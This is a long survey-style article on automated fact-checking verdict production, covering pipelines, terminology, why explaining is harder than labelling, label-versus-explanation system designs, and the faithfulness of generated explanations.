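# Verdict production in automated fact-checking: how systems write explanations of whether a claim is true

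## What a written verdict is and where it comes in the fact-checking pipeline

Fact-checking means assessing whether a written or spoken claim is true. Newspapers, magazines and book publishers check their own material before they print it. Over the past twenty years, independent organisations have also begun to check claims that politicians, broadcasters and social media users have already made in public. Automated fact-checking uses software for some or all of this work. The software can produce a veracity label, such as "true", "false" or "half true", and a verdict, which is a short text explaining how true the claim is and why. Verdict production is the automatic writing of that text.

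### One claim and its verdict

*Covid-19 vaccines don’t cause immunodeficiency syndrome* (2022), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, contains a claim, a long article and a short verdict. The claim, from a blog named The Exposé, was that vaccinated people might be developing a vaccine-induced form of AIDS.

The article is about 600 words long. The Exposé had used Covid-19 case rates from the UK Health Security Agency, which were higher among vaccinated adults, to calculate a vaccine effectiveness of minus 183 per cent. The agency had warned against using its figures in this way. Vaccinated and unvaccinated people differ in how often they take tests, how vulnerable they are, how they socialise and how many have already had the disease.

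The size of the unvaccinated group is also uncertain. The agency estimated it by subtracting vaccinated people from everyone on the registers of family doctors, which include some people who have moved abroad and may count others twice. Overestimating the group makes its case rate look too low. If 10,000 cases occur among a million unvaccinated people, the rate is 1 per cent, but if the registers wrongly add another million people, the calculated rate is 0.5 per cent. Full Fact then cited studies in which three vaccine doses protected strongly against severe illness but much less against symptoms from the Omicron variant.

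The page opens with two sentences for readers in a hurry. They begin "False. This is based on incorrectly using Covid-19 case rates" and go on to explain that the blog had misused those rates to argue that vaccination raises a person's risk of infection.

The word "false" alone could equally describe a forged document, an invented patient or an arithmetic error. The other twenty-two words identify the error as a misuse of genuine official statistics, so a reader who meets the same numbers again can recognise the argument. This is useful because The Exposé had made such claims repeatedly. The verdict doesn't explain why case rates mislead, give figures on how well the vaccines work, or mention the immune system. In effect, Full Fact used the verdict to answer the blog's argument for the claim and left the claim itself to the article.

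Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023), in *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations*, used this item to illustrate the task. They also collected 1,838 sets of claim, article and verdict from the charity's website. The average article has 632 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and the average verdict has 30. In their matching collection from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, the averages are 818 and 114. The amount of explanation in a verdict therefore depends heavily on the site's house style.

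### How professional fact-checkers reach a verdict

*Through Smoke and Mirrors of the Post-Truth Era*, Russo's 2026 doctoral thesis on verdict production, divides professional fact-checking into four stages: choosing a claim, gathering evidence, writing the article and stating the verdict.

Choosing which claims to check takes a lot of work. According to Full Fact (2025), one member of staff monitors politicians' broadcast interviews each morning while colleagues search newspapers, websites and social media. The team then weighs how prominent a claim is, how often people repeat it and how much harm it could do. Staff have seen well over 50 instances of the number of patients on National Health Service waiting lists being confused with the number of cases. The team excludes opinions at this stage because they cannot be checked.

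According to Full Fact's *How we fact check*, staff should ask the claimant for a source, consult experts where necessary, and find at least two sources for the central claim unless only one relevant source exists. A staff member writes the article, another researcher reviews it, and a summary of the claim and conclusion goes at the top. Software helps the charity find claims and spot repeats, but its *Frequently asked questions* says that staff research, write and edit every check themselves.

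Accounts of the workflow differ on whether the verdict comes before or after the article is written. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), which draws on earlier studies of fact-checkers, puts the verdict first. Much of the disagreement arises because "verdict" can mean either a label or a text that condenses the article. A newsroom can settle on a label before anyone drafts the article, but the text has to wait until the article is written. PolitiFact combines the two orders. The reporter writes the article with a recommended rating, and a panel of at least three editors then decides the final rating.

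Those editors use a six-step scale, the Truth-O-Meter. WRAL, a North Carolina television station that applies the same scale, defines "half true" in *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* as partly accurate but missing important details or context. The lowest step, "pants on fire", is for statements that are inaccurate and ridiculous. Full Fact has no scale. It considers ratings "reductive" in some contexts because many claims are not simply true or false but lack vital context. Its vaccine verdict nevertheless opens with "False". Written verdicts often contain a label, which is one reason people confuse the two.

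### The automated pipeline

Checking a single claim can take a professional several hours or several days, which is the usual reason given for automating the work. In 2014 the computer scientists Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel proposed breaking it into a chain of language-processing tasks. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) turned that idea into a three-stage framework in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, and much later research has adopted it.

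Claim detection picks out the statements that need checking. Most systems select "check-worthy" claims, those whose truth the general public would want to know. For example, a statement that six million Americans had Covid-19 in a given month is check-worthy, but "water is wet" is not. Some researchers instead ask whether a claim is checkable, which rules out a remark about when the speaker woke up that morning.

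Evidence retrieval searches text, tables, images or databases for information that bears on the claim. Most systems assume that their source, such as Wikipedia or search engine results, is trustworthy, and treat a claim as true when it agrees with that source. Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because the system often does not assess the evidence itself. In the vaccine item, for example, a system could be misled if it retrieved the agency's case rates without the agency's warning about them, because the real official numbers appear to favour The Exposé.

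Claim verification, the last stage, has two parts. Veracity prediction is a classification task in which the system chooses a label from a fixed list, which has between 2 and 27 entries across research datasets. Verdict production writes the explanation from the claim, the evidence and, in some systems, the label. *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2024) gives the example of a claim that the director of the film *Legend* is English. The retrieved evidence is that Brian Helgeland directed it and holds only American citizenship. Veracity prediction labels the claim "false", and verdict production writes a sentence explaining that Helgeland, who directed the film, is American and not English.

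Guo and colleagues kept the explanation inside the third stage because some systems reach their label by explicit logical rules, and the chain of rules already serves as the explanation, with no separate step. Other researchers count a fourth stage. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) adds it for "explainable" fact-checking only, and Warren and colleagues list explanation generation as a primary task alongside the other three. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), one model writes the explanation and gives the label in the same final stage.

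Older systems explained their verdicts by highlighting the words in the evidence that they had weighted most heavily, or by listing facts as triples of subject, predicate and object. Eldifrawi and colleagues found that most recent research uses natural-language text because readers understand it most easily. Explanations are also meant to persuade, as Guo and colleagues argue that merely calling a claim false often fails to convince people.

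CheckThat! is a research series that sets shared tasks covering the stages of fact-checking. Its 2026 round made the most recent extension, from short verdicts to complete fact-checking articles with citations, which systems write from a claim, a label and a set of source documents (*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, 2026).

### What "verdict" means

Researchers use "verdict" for both the label and the written explanation. The older meaning is the label. *FEVER* (2018), which introduced a large and influential collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, includes an example claim that ends with the line "Verdict: Supported". Russo and colleagues use the word for the paragraph of explanation and note in a footnote that other work uses it for the label, but they also call the choice of label "verdict prediction".

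Researchers use the phrase "verdict generation" for two tasks. Russo uses it for writing an explanation. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a task in which a model chooses between "supports" and "refutes" without writing an explanation.

| Work | Term for the label | Term for the written text |
|---|---|---|
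| Guo and colleagues | verdict | justification |
| Eldifrawi and colleagues | veracity verdict | justification |
| Warren and colleagues | verdict | explanation |
| Russo | degree of truthfulness | verdict |
| Bernardelle and colleagues | verdict | (none written) |

Papers can use the word "verdict" differently even when they share data. Russo and colleagues built EuroVerdict, a collection of claims, fact-checking articles and written verdicts in eight European languages, to train models to write verdicts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) takes its articles from EuroVerdict to test whether models judge claims correctly. Its procedure deletes every sentence that names a "verdict label" or gives away the fact-checker's conclusion, so that the model cannot copy the answer.

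From here on, "veracity label" means the class and "veracity prediction" means choosing it automatically. "Verdict" means the short written text, and "verdict production" means generating it, whatever a paper calls the task. A "fact-checking article" is the long report by a professional, and "evidence" is the documents or passages that the label or verdict is based on.

### Two senses of "two-stage"

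The term "two-stage" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. It can mean that a system first classifies the claim and then writes an explanation of the label, or that it first retrieves documents and then writes from them. A system can have either feature without the other.

*ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a system that retrieves evidence in one stage and produces the verdict in a second. It turns the claim into web searches, collects articles, summarises what they contain about the claim and combines the summaries. If the combined evidence is insufficient, it searches again. Once it has enough evidence, it determines the label and writes the explanation in a single step.

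The system in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* is two-stage in both senses, since it takes the professional fact-checkers' label as input and cleans, selects and groups passages from the supplied documents before it writes. Neither sense applies to the 2023 experiments of Russo and colleagues, where each claim came with its own fact-checking article and the models only had to condense it.

A system that chooses the label first can write a fluent defence of a wrong label, while the other design may faithfully summarise the wrong documents if its search returns them.

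### Language models and the ways of using them

Nearly all current systems write their verdicts with a language model, a program that has learned from large quantities of text to estimate which token comes next. (A token, for these models, is a word or a piece of one.) The model writes by repeating that estimate. If W₀ is the text it starts from, the probability of a continuation of T tokens is a product of single steps:

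P(w₁ … w_T | W₀) = P(w₁ | W₀) × P(w₂ | w₁, W₀) × … × P(w_T | w₁ … w_{T−1}, W₀)

In verdict production, the prompt W₀ usually contains an instruction, the claim and some evidence. The product has no term for truth, so a sentence can be a very likely continuation without being supported by the evidence. Researchers call such output hallucination. In the vaccine case, it might be an invented infection figure attributed to the health agency. Large language models (LLMs) have billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and can follow instructions on tasks they weren't specially trained for.

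Developers adapt a model to verdict production in two main ways, fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the task, such as the triples from Full Fact, which changes its parameters. The model learns the length and tone of the examples along with the task. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. In zero-shot prompting, the user describes the task in the prompt without giving a worked example. One-shot and few-shot prompting add one or several examples.

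When a fact-checking article already exists, verdict production resembles summarisation, which can be extractive or abstractive. An extractive system scores the article's sentences and copies out the best, which keeps the original wording but can read as disconnected fragments. For the vaccine item, it might select two sentences near the end, where Full Fact concluded that the case rates should not be used to estimate vaccine effectiveness, and so cannot show that vaccination raises the risk of infection. These sentences are close to the real verdict but don't include the word "false". An abstractive system writes new sentences, as Full Fact's writer did. The result reads better, but the system may hallucinate.

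A new claim may not yet have a fact-checking article to summarise. Systems usually handle such claims with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds relevant passages in a document collection and a language model receives them in its prompt together with the claim. Developers can update the collection without retraining the model, and readers can compare the verdict with its sources. Russo presents RAG as a way to reduce hallucination and to produce verdicts without an existing fact-check.

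Supplying evidence does not guarantee that the model will use it. Bernardelle and colleagues tested this on veracity prediction, with five open models from 2024 and 2025 and three sets of claims. Without evidence, the models chose the right label for 53 to 83 per cent of claims, which means they had already learned much relevant knowledge in training. Adding exactly the right evidence raised accuracy by between 1 and 20 percentage points. The researchers then placed the same evidence within unrelated text, taken from Wikipedia's page on llamas, and varied its position in the prompt. Accuracy generally fell as the prompt grew longer, and it was lower when the evidence was in the middle than at the beginning or end.

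## Why explaining is harder than labelling

Russo and colleagues write that verdict production "has proven to be more challenging" than veracity prediction. They give no measurement of this, but they point out that in earlier methods, copied sentences lack context and newly written ones may go beyond the evidence. These problems show that writing verdicts is hard, but not that it is harder than choosing a label.

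### The oil-spill claim

In June 2010, during the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, Eric Johnson, a Republican candidate for governor, defended offshore drilling in a blog post. He called the spill an exception and wrote that America's last major spill from a drilling accident had happened in 1969. Mariano (2010) checked the claim for PolitiFact in *Johnson says last major drilling spill was in 1969*. It later became the opening example in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), the first study of how to automatically write explanations of whether a claim is true.

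Labelling a claim takes very little evidence. The system has to pick one of six ratings, and a single fact rules out "true": two American offshore wells blew out in 1970, and both spills rank among the ten largest of their kind in the world.

That fact alone is a poor explanation. A reader who knew only about 1970 could reply that Johnson was one year out and that his real point, four decades without a major spill, still held. Mariano also examined the word "major". Industry figures list 14 blowouts at American marine wells between 1969 and 2007, but the six after 1990 released fewer than 13,700 barrels in total, compared with 100,000 in 1969. By volume, Johnson looks nearly right. But three scientists told Mariano that volume has little to do with harm. A ship that ran aground off Massachusetts in 1969 spilled only about 4,500 barrels, yet shellfish beds there stayed tainted for more than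 a decade.

A good verdict on this claim therefore has to include:

- the two spills of 1970 and their size;
- the reason volume is a poor measure of harm;
- the concession that the 1969 spill was the country's largest;
- the step from these points to the rating.

It also has to use each fact for the right purpose. The Massachusetts oil came from a ship, and Mariano's other example, a 1986 spill in Panama, came from a storage container. Neither was an American drilling accident, so a system that cited them as later spills that disprove Johnson's claim would label the claim correctly but give a bad reason.

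Atanasova and colleagues mistakenly print the rating as "Half-True". Mariano rated the claim "False", and PolitiFact repeated that rating in a later article. The verdict is easy to misread as supporting "Half-True" because it opens by conceding that the nation's largest blowout took place in 1969. But Johnson claimed that this spill was the last major one, and its size doesn't make that partly true. The dataset's creators had also deleted every sentence that named the rating, so that classifiers could not copy it.

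### Where the difficulty comes from

A system that guesses among six ratings will be right about one time in six, but guessing doesn't work for text. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce 50,000³⁰, or roughly 10¹⁴¹, different strings of 30 tokens, the average length of a Full Fact verdict. Nearly all of them are gibberish, which language models easily avoid. The hard part is choosing among the readable strings, most of which are wrong.

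A verdict can also be written in many acceptable ways. Mariano could have led with the scientists or put the concession last. This makes verdicts hard to judge as well as to write. When Atanasova and colleagues asked three annotators to rank three explanations for each of 40 claims, agreement on overall quality was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Automatic scores, which mostly count shared words, are a weak substitute for human judgement.

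One sufficient piece of evidence can justify a label, but a verdict should cover everything that matters. Guo and colleagues argue that it must explain how the system used the evidence, state any assumptions and show the reasoning. Professional fact-checkers also want to know what is uncertain or missing, according to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). Even PolitiFact's verdict leaves out a relevant news report, supplied by Johnson's campaign, in which a federal agency called the 1969 spill the last "significant" one. Mariano mentions the report only in the article.

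A system that explains its verdict can invent sources, an error that is impossible when it only outputs a label. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Chinese misinformation, gives the example of a rumour that a butcher in Jilin province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. Police found that no such case had occurred, but a language model called the story "not a rumor" and cited a police report and confirmation from the local government. Fabrication of this kind was the most common flaw annotators found, accounting for 1,703 of 4,891 faulty explanations.

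Models also have fewer good examples of explanations than of labels to learn from. FEVER contains 185,445 labelled claims. Russo and colleagues began with a PolitiFact dataset of 12,836 claims, but in some entries a program had extracted the last five sentences of the article as the "verdict". They discarded those entries, which left 6,451 claims. Collecting more data could reduce this shortage.

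Labelling is also easier because a system can sometimes guess a label from the claim's wording. Guo and colleagues report that classifiers trained on FEVER relied largely on telltale words in the claims. More recently, *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) includes tests in which models are given only the claim. AVeriTeC, a shared task on checking real-world claims against web pages, guards against such guessing in its scoring. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that a correct label counts only if the system's evidence also passes a threshold. Wording helps much less in writing a verdict, since nothing in Johnson's sentence hints at the spills of 1970.

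### Right labels with wrong reasons

If labels and explanations were equally difficult, the systems with the best labels should also give the best reasons. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, 16 models, the newest of them from mid-2025, checked 400 claims that each combined several facts. Four AI judges compared the models' work in pairs and assessed each explanation for helpfulness, informativeness, soundness and readability. The researchers converted the results into ratings like those of chess players. If models a and b have ratings R_a and R_b, the probability that the judges prefer a is:

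P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label most often, for 66.5 per cent of claims, but ranked fourth overall. DeepSeek-R1 ranked second overall, although it chose the right label for only 55.1 per cent of claims, not far above chance with two labels. OpenAI's o3 was nearly as accurate as Gemini, at 65.0 per cent, and its rating for sound reasoning was much higher, at 1,293 against 1,082. Under the rating formula, judges would prefer o3's reasoning to Gemini's in 77 per cent of comparisons.

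These are relative rankings, and the judges' joint vote agreed with human experts only 75 per cent of the time. The rankings also don't measure how often a correct label came with a bad reason. In a side experiment that comes closer to doing so, the researchers took 85 claims that all the models had labelled correctly and had another model rewrite them to mean the opposite. The models' average accuracy fell to 68 per cent on the rewritten claims. A model that knew why the original was true should have rejected its opposite, so the models probably got some of the original answers right for other reasons. But part of the drop was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen only claims that every model got right, sometimes perhaps by luck.

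Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, counted how often models gave a correct verdict with wrong reasoning. They had two language models write 92 news stories containing errors, including one about a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. Three models from 2024 then judged whether each story was accurate, and the researchers checked the answers by hand. Of the 210 correct assessments, 21 (10 per cent) came with wrong reasoning. The share ranged from 1 in 38 to 6 in 37 across the pairings of writer and judge. Because every story contained something false, a model could be right just by answering "false".

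*CANDY* found, by contrast, that bad explanations usually accompanied wrong labels. Annotators compared 22,000 explanations by eleven models with published rebuttals of the rumours. Of the 4,891 flawed explanations, 4,463 accompanied a wrong label and only 428 a right one, so correct labels with flawed reasons made up about 2 per cent of all explanations. However, the rebuttals averaged only 64 tokens, which is enough to expose a false statement but often too little to reveal that an explanation has left something out.

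Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, applied a stricter test to 84 false health claims. Each claim cited a real study that did not support it, and experts at the fact-checking site Health Feedback had reviewed each one. The researchers divided the models' explanations into reasoning paths, each leading from the study's findings to a named fallacy, such as hasty generalisation. If a path differed from the expert's, they checked whether the study supported it and whether it was relevant and sufficient to justify the label. They analysed paths only from answers that correctly labelled the claim "incorrect". The table gives percentages.

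| Model | Claims labelled "incorrect" without evidence | Claims labelled "incorrect" with the full study | Paths matching the expert's | Different but valid paths | Rejected paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 19.0 | 62.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1 | 73.4 | 10.2 | 70.1 | 19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 75.0 | 13.1 |

Most of the reasoning paths that differed from the expert's were valid, which supports the point that a claim can have many acceptable explanations. For example, the expert identified a hasty generalisation in a claim about the drug hydroxychloroquine. A model identified the same fault and correctly added that the claim ignored relevant evidence. Between 13 and 20 per cent of paths failed even though the label was right. More than half of those were consistent with the study but did not fully justify the label, so incomplete reasoning was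 a more common fault than unsupported statements.

The models also labelled more claims correctly without the study than with it. Since every claim was false, a model inclined to answer "incorrect" would do well without knowing anything, and the reviews may have been in the models' training data. The rejection rates are also uncertain. One of the researchers judged whether the study supported each path, knowing which model had written it. After the doubtful cases were checked again, the share of Qwen's paths judged to be supported rose from 50 to 81 per cent.

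The results range from 2 to nearly 20 per cent, but the studies used different models and claims, and *Beyond Verdicts* counts reasoning paths while the other two count whole answers. The strictness of the test probably explains part of the gap, since the highest rates come from the study that checked whether the reasons were sufficient as well as accurate.

### Neglect

Researchers have also worked much less on explanations. *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos, 2023) examined the introductions of 100 highly cited papers and identified the accounts they gave of what the technology was for. Of these accounts, 79.3 per cent involved classifying or scoring veracity and 6.9 per cent involved producing justifications. One account could involve both.

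The figures show that researchers neglected explanations, but they don't establish that explaining is harder than labelling. Researchers may have avoided explanations because they were hard, but labels were also easier to score and came with larger datasets. The emphasis on labels did not match the papers' aims. Among papers that aimed to replace professional fact-checkers, 81 per cent relied on classification and 31 per cent included evidence retrieval, although good professional fact-checks are mainly about finding and explaining evidence. More recent evaluations pay more attention to explanations. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* rates them separately, and *FACT-AUDIT* (2025) requires every model to give a justification as well as a label.

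### The case that labels are just as hard

Labels are easy mainly when there are two of them. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) reports results in macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. The best models scored 0.81 when they chose between two labels, after the researchers had dropped half-true claims. With five labels the best score was 0.42. Atanasova and colleagues' classifier stayed below 0.5 on PolitiFact's six ratings even when it could read the human-written verdict, and their annotators struggled to tell the six apart. In the 2025 AVeriTeC task, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence, according to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*

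For some claims, writing an explanation may even be easier than choosing a label. Guo and colleagues point out that ratings such as "half true" often cover several statements at once. If a politician says that both unemployment and productivity have improved, and only one has, a single label has to cover both statements, but a written verdict can specify which one is true.

Labelling and explaining are also scored on different scales. Atanasova and colleagues' joint system scored 0.32 out of 1 for its labels and 35 out of 100 for the words its explanations shared with the human ones. Neither score can be converted into the other, so we can't tell which task the system did better. No measurement therefore supports the general claim that explaining is harder. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that a correct label doesn't guarantee a sound and complete explanation.

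The difficulty of explaining has changed as well. The 2020 systems could only copy sentences, and one of their explanations ended with the fragment "Rubio: 'The temporary modifications.'" Current models write fluent paragraphs. In the stage-by-stage benchmark, they differed less in readability than in informativeness, which measures whether an explanation includes the key facts. The gap between the best and worst models was 397 points for readability and 510 for informativeness. Greater capability alone may not solve this. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether language models' justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones on mathematical and factual questions. Larger models and further training did not consistently make the justifications more useful for this.

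## Which comes first, the label or the explanation

Whether a label and its explanation agree depends partly on how the system connects them. Eldifrawi and colleagues sort fact-checking systems into four designs, all of which start from a claim and some evidence. The designs differ in whether the system uses the label to write the explanation, uses the explanation to choose the label, or does neither.

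| Design | The label rests on | The explanation rests on | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | claim and evidence | claim and evidence | The text contradicts the label |
| One joint model | claim and evidence, through shared layers | the same shared layers | One misreading spoils both outputs |
| Label first | claim and evidence | claim, evidence and label | The text rationalises a wrong label |
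| Explanation first | claim, evidence and explanation | claim and evidence | A wrong text misleads the label |

### The four designs

One example in their survey is the claim that the director of the film *Interstellar* was born in 1960. According to the evidence, Christopher Nolan directed the film and was born on 30 July 1970.

Separate modules are the oldest design. One program chooses the label, another writes the text, and neither receives the other's output. The classifier might label the claim "true" while the text gives Nolan's birth year as 1970. Suppose there are two labels, each module reaches the right conclusion on 80 per cent of claims, and their errors are independent. The modules contradict each other when exactly one is wrong, which is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 per cent, of claims. In practice, both modules tend to fail on hard claims, so the true share should be lower. Separate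 modules make it easy for developers to trace a mistake to its source.

A joint model learns to predict the label and produce the explanation together, using the same internal layers for both. Sharing layers can improve the explanation, as it did for Atanasova and colleagues in 2020, and it makes contradictions less likely. But the label and explanation can still disagree, and an error in the shared layers, such as mixing up Nolan with another director, may make both wrong.

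In a label-first system, the classifier passes its label to the module that writes the text, so the text usually agrees with the label. Developers can also combine specialised models, such as one for the words of a post and another for its picture. But if the classifier wrongly labels the *Interstellar* claim "true", the writing module has to support that label, perhaps by omitting the birth date or inventing another. Systems that draft a whole article from a professional fact-checker's label avoid this problem as long as the professional is right.

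An explanation-first system breaks the claim into parts, checks each part against the evidence, and labels the claim "true" only if every part holds. Here it would establish that *Interstellar* is a film, that Nolan directed it and that he was born in 1970, and then conclude that the claim is false. This design dominated the newest research that Eldifrawi and colleagues surveyed in 2024, but its errors accumulate. If a system judges each part correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it accepts a true claim with three parts only 73 per cent of the time. The design was also expensive, with one such method costing 20 dollars per 100 claims through OpenAI's paid service.

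When a single language model writes both outputs, the order in which it writes them decides what can influence what. If X is the claim with its evidence, y the label and e the explanation, probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint probability:

P(y, e | X) = P(y | X) × P(e | y, X) = P(e | X) × P(y | e, X)

A perfectly consistent model would give the same results whether it wrote the label or the explanation first, but real models don't. When a model that writes from left to right puts the label first, the written explanation cannot have influenced the label because it doesn't exist yet. Writing the explanation first makes that influence possible but doesn't guarantee it.

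### Explanations from the system's own workings

Before language models wrote fluent explanations, researchers tried to show readers part of the calculation behind the label. Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues (2018), in *DeClarE*, did this with attention, a mechanism that assigns each word a weight. Their system searches the web for articles about a claim and extracts a 100-word passage from each. It then combines every word in the passage with an average of the claim's words to compute a relevance score, a_k for word k, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

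α_k = exp(a_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

Words with larger weights contribute more to an article's credibility score, and the average score across all the articles determines the label. The explanation is the passage itself, with the most heavily weighted words shaded darkest.

In one example, the Democratic senator Barbara Boxer claimed that her Republican opponent's plan would mean slashing Social Security and Medicare. The system labelled the claim false and highlighted "barely true" and "sketchy evidence" in a *New York Times* passage that was reporting a fact-checker's conclusion about the same claim. Popat and colleagues had removed PolitiFact and Snopes pages from the search results to avoid bias, but the newspaper repeated the rating. The highlighting showed readers the fact-checker's verdict without explaining why the evidence was sketchy.

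*dEFEND* (Shu, Cui and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to news stories and the comments social media users post about them. The system scores how closely each sentence relates to each comment and uses these scores to weight both. It presents the top-ranked sentences and comments as the explanation. For a false story that Mike Pence had called Michelle Obama the most vulgar first lady ever, a useful comment asked where Pence had said this, since the commenter had just watched him on CBS. The system ranked explanatory comments about 30 per cent better than competing methods, but it can't do this for a story that nobody has commented on yet.

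Other researchers used logical rules over knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as triples such as "Sadiq Khan, mayor of, London". Gad-Elrab, Stepanova and colleagues (2019), in *ExFaKT*, wanted to help the people who maintain such databases. Articles rarely mention that Khan is a British citizen, so a direct search for that fact may fail. Their system rewrites the fact into easier ones with a Horn rule, which draws one conclusion when all of its conditions hold:

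citizenOf(X, Y) ← mayorOf(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y)

The mayor of a city is normally a citizen of the country where the city is. The system then looks for evidence that Khan is mayor of London and that London is in the United Kingdom, and uses these two facts as its explanation.

The word "normally" matters, because such rules have exceptions. Ahmadi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Fact Checking with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, dealt with this by attaching weights to rules that a program had mined from DBpedia, a knowledge graph built from Wikipedia. If a rule has support s, a measure of how well it fits the examples, its weight is:

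w = ln(s / (1 − s))

One rule states that someone born after a company's founding year did not found it. This rule has a support of 0.97 and a weight of about 3.5. It refutes the claim that Elon Musk founded Chevrolet, because the company was founded in 1911 and Musk was born in 1971. A rule with a support of 0.56 has a weight of only about 0.24. When rules conflict, the program chooses the most probable overall answer, so rules with higher weights count for more.

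The researchers tested the system on 2,400 claims about four relations, including marriage and place of death. For 100 true claims about where someone died, the weighted rules on average labelled 58 correctly and none incorrectly, and left 42 undecided because no rule applied. Searching the web for missing facts reduced the undecided claims to 17, but 21 claims were then labelled incorrectly.

### Why these methods lost ground

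The words a system highlights may not be the reasons for its label. Russo cites experiments in which removing heavily weighted words left a model's output unchanged, while removing lightly weighted words sometimes changed it a great deal. One cause is that attention weights apply to internal representations that already contain information from neighbouring words, so a high weight on "sketchy" may reflect the whole sentence. Tests by Popat and colleagues also suggest their system did not depend heavily on attention. On PolitiFact claims, the basic version without attention and the version with it both had a macro F1 score of 0.66.

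Rules do show how the system reached its label, but they cover few claims. Russo notes that a claim has to fit into a triple, which excludes many statements about time, cause or possibility, and that the knowledge graph has to contain the relevant facts. Eric Johnson's claim about the last "major" drilling spill would meet neither requirement, since no triple records what qualifies as major.

Lay readers also struggle with both formats. Highlights make little sense to people who don't know what the weights mean, and Eldifrawi and colleagues consider triples hard for non-experts to read. Rules may be easier to understand, since university students with no experience of knowledge graphs wrote a good number of usable ones for Gad-Elrab and colleagues in under an hour. Research on rules continues. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, includes work that connects language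 models to the kind of logic program Ahmadi and colleagues used.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation "faithful" in two senses. Faithfulness to the evidence means that the sources support everything in the explanation. Faithfulness to the model means that the explanation reflects how the system reached its label.

Suppose a language model receives the claim about Musk and Chevrolet with documents that contain both dates. It labels the claim "false" and explains that Musk was born 60 years after the company's founding. This explanation is faithful to the evidence. But if the model would have given the same label with the dates deleted, because its training texts name other people as Chevrolet's founders, the dates played no part in the label and the explanation isn't faithful to the model. The same explanation from the rule-based program would be faithful to both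 the evidence and the program, because the dates trigger its rule.

The label can also follow from the explanation, even when the evidence does not support that explanation. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) gives an example using the true claim that the Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence confirmed only the appointment and contained no dates. A model wrote an explanation saying that the confirmation took place on September 26, and when it was then given this explanation and had to choose a label, it chose "refuted".

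An explanation can be faithful in both senses and still give a poor reason for the verdict. The system built by Ahmadi and colleagues rejected a claim that Michael White had studied at the University of Texas at Austin, partly because he worked there. The system did use that fact, but many people work where they once studied.

Faithfulness to the evidence matters most to a reader checking one claim. Someone deciding whether to trust the system on the next claim has more use for faithfulness to the model, because it shows whether a correct verdict was reached on good grounds or by luck.

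### Testing whether the text drives the label

Devasier used LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, to test the connection between the label and the explanation. It starts with a row of blanks and fills them in any order, and each token can depend on all the others. An experimenter can therefore fix one part of the output, such as the label, and let the model fill in the rest.

Devasier compared LLaDA with two models of similar size that write from left to right. The models had to label each claim as supported or refuted and write an explanation of about 48 tokens. The claims came from AVeriTeC, with evidence that people had collected as questions and answers. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent.

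| Model | Label first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7 | 72.5 |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5 | 88.0 |

Whether the label or the explanation came first made little difference. For Qwen3, this may be because it ran in a mode that produces a long chain of reasoning before the answer. LLaDA filled in the label within the first few steps, before the explanation, even when the prompt asked for the explanation first.

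Devasier then prevented LLaDA from filling in the label until it had written a set share of the output. Accuracy was 86.2 per cent with no delay and 86.6 per cent with a 25 per cent delay, a stretch of output that consisted mainly of formatting. It fell to 79.2 per cent at a 50 per cent delay and to 71.9 per cent at 90 per cent. The model often had the right label early and then reversed it as errors in the text accumulated, an effect Devasier calls "refinement drift".

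Two further tests examined separately how the label affects the explanation and how the explanation affects the label. In one, Devasier gave the model a wrong label and had it write the explanation. In 44 per cent of cases the explanation contradicted the label and supported the right answer. In the other 56 per cent it justified the wrong label, through faulty logic (37 per cent of all cases), invented facts (13 per cent) or other faults (6 per cent).

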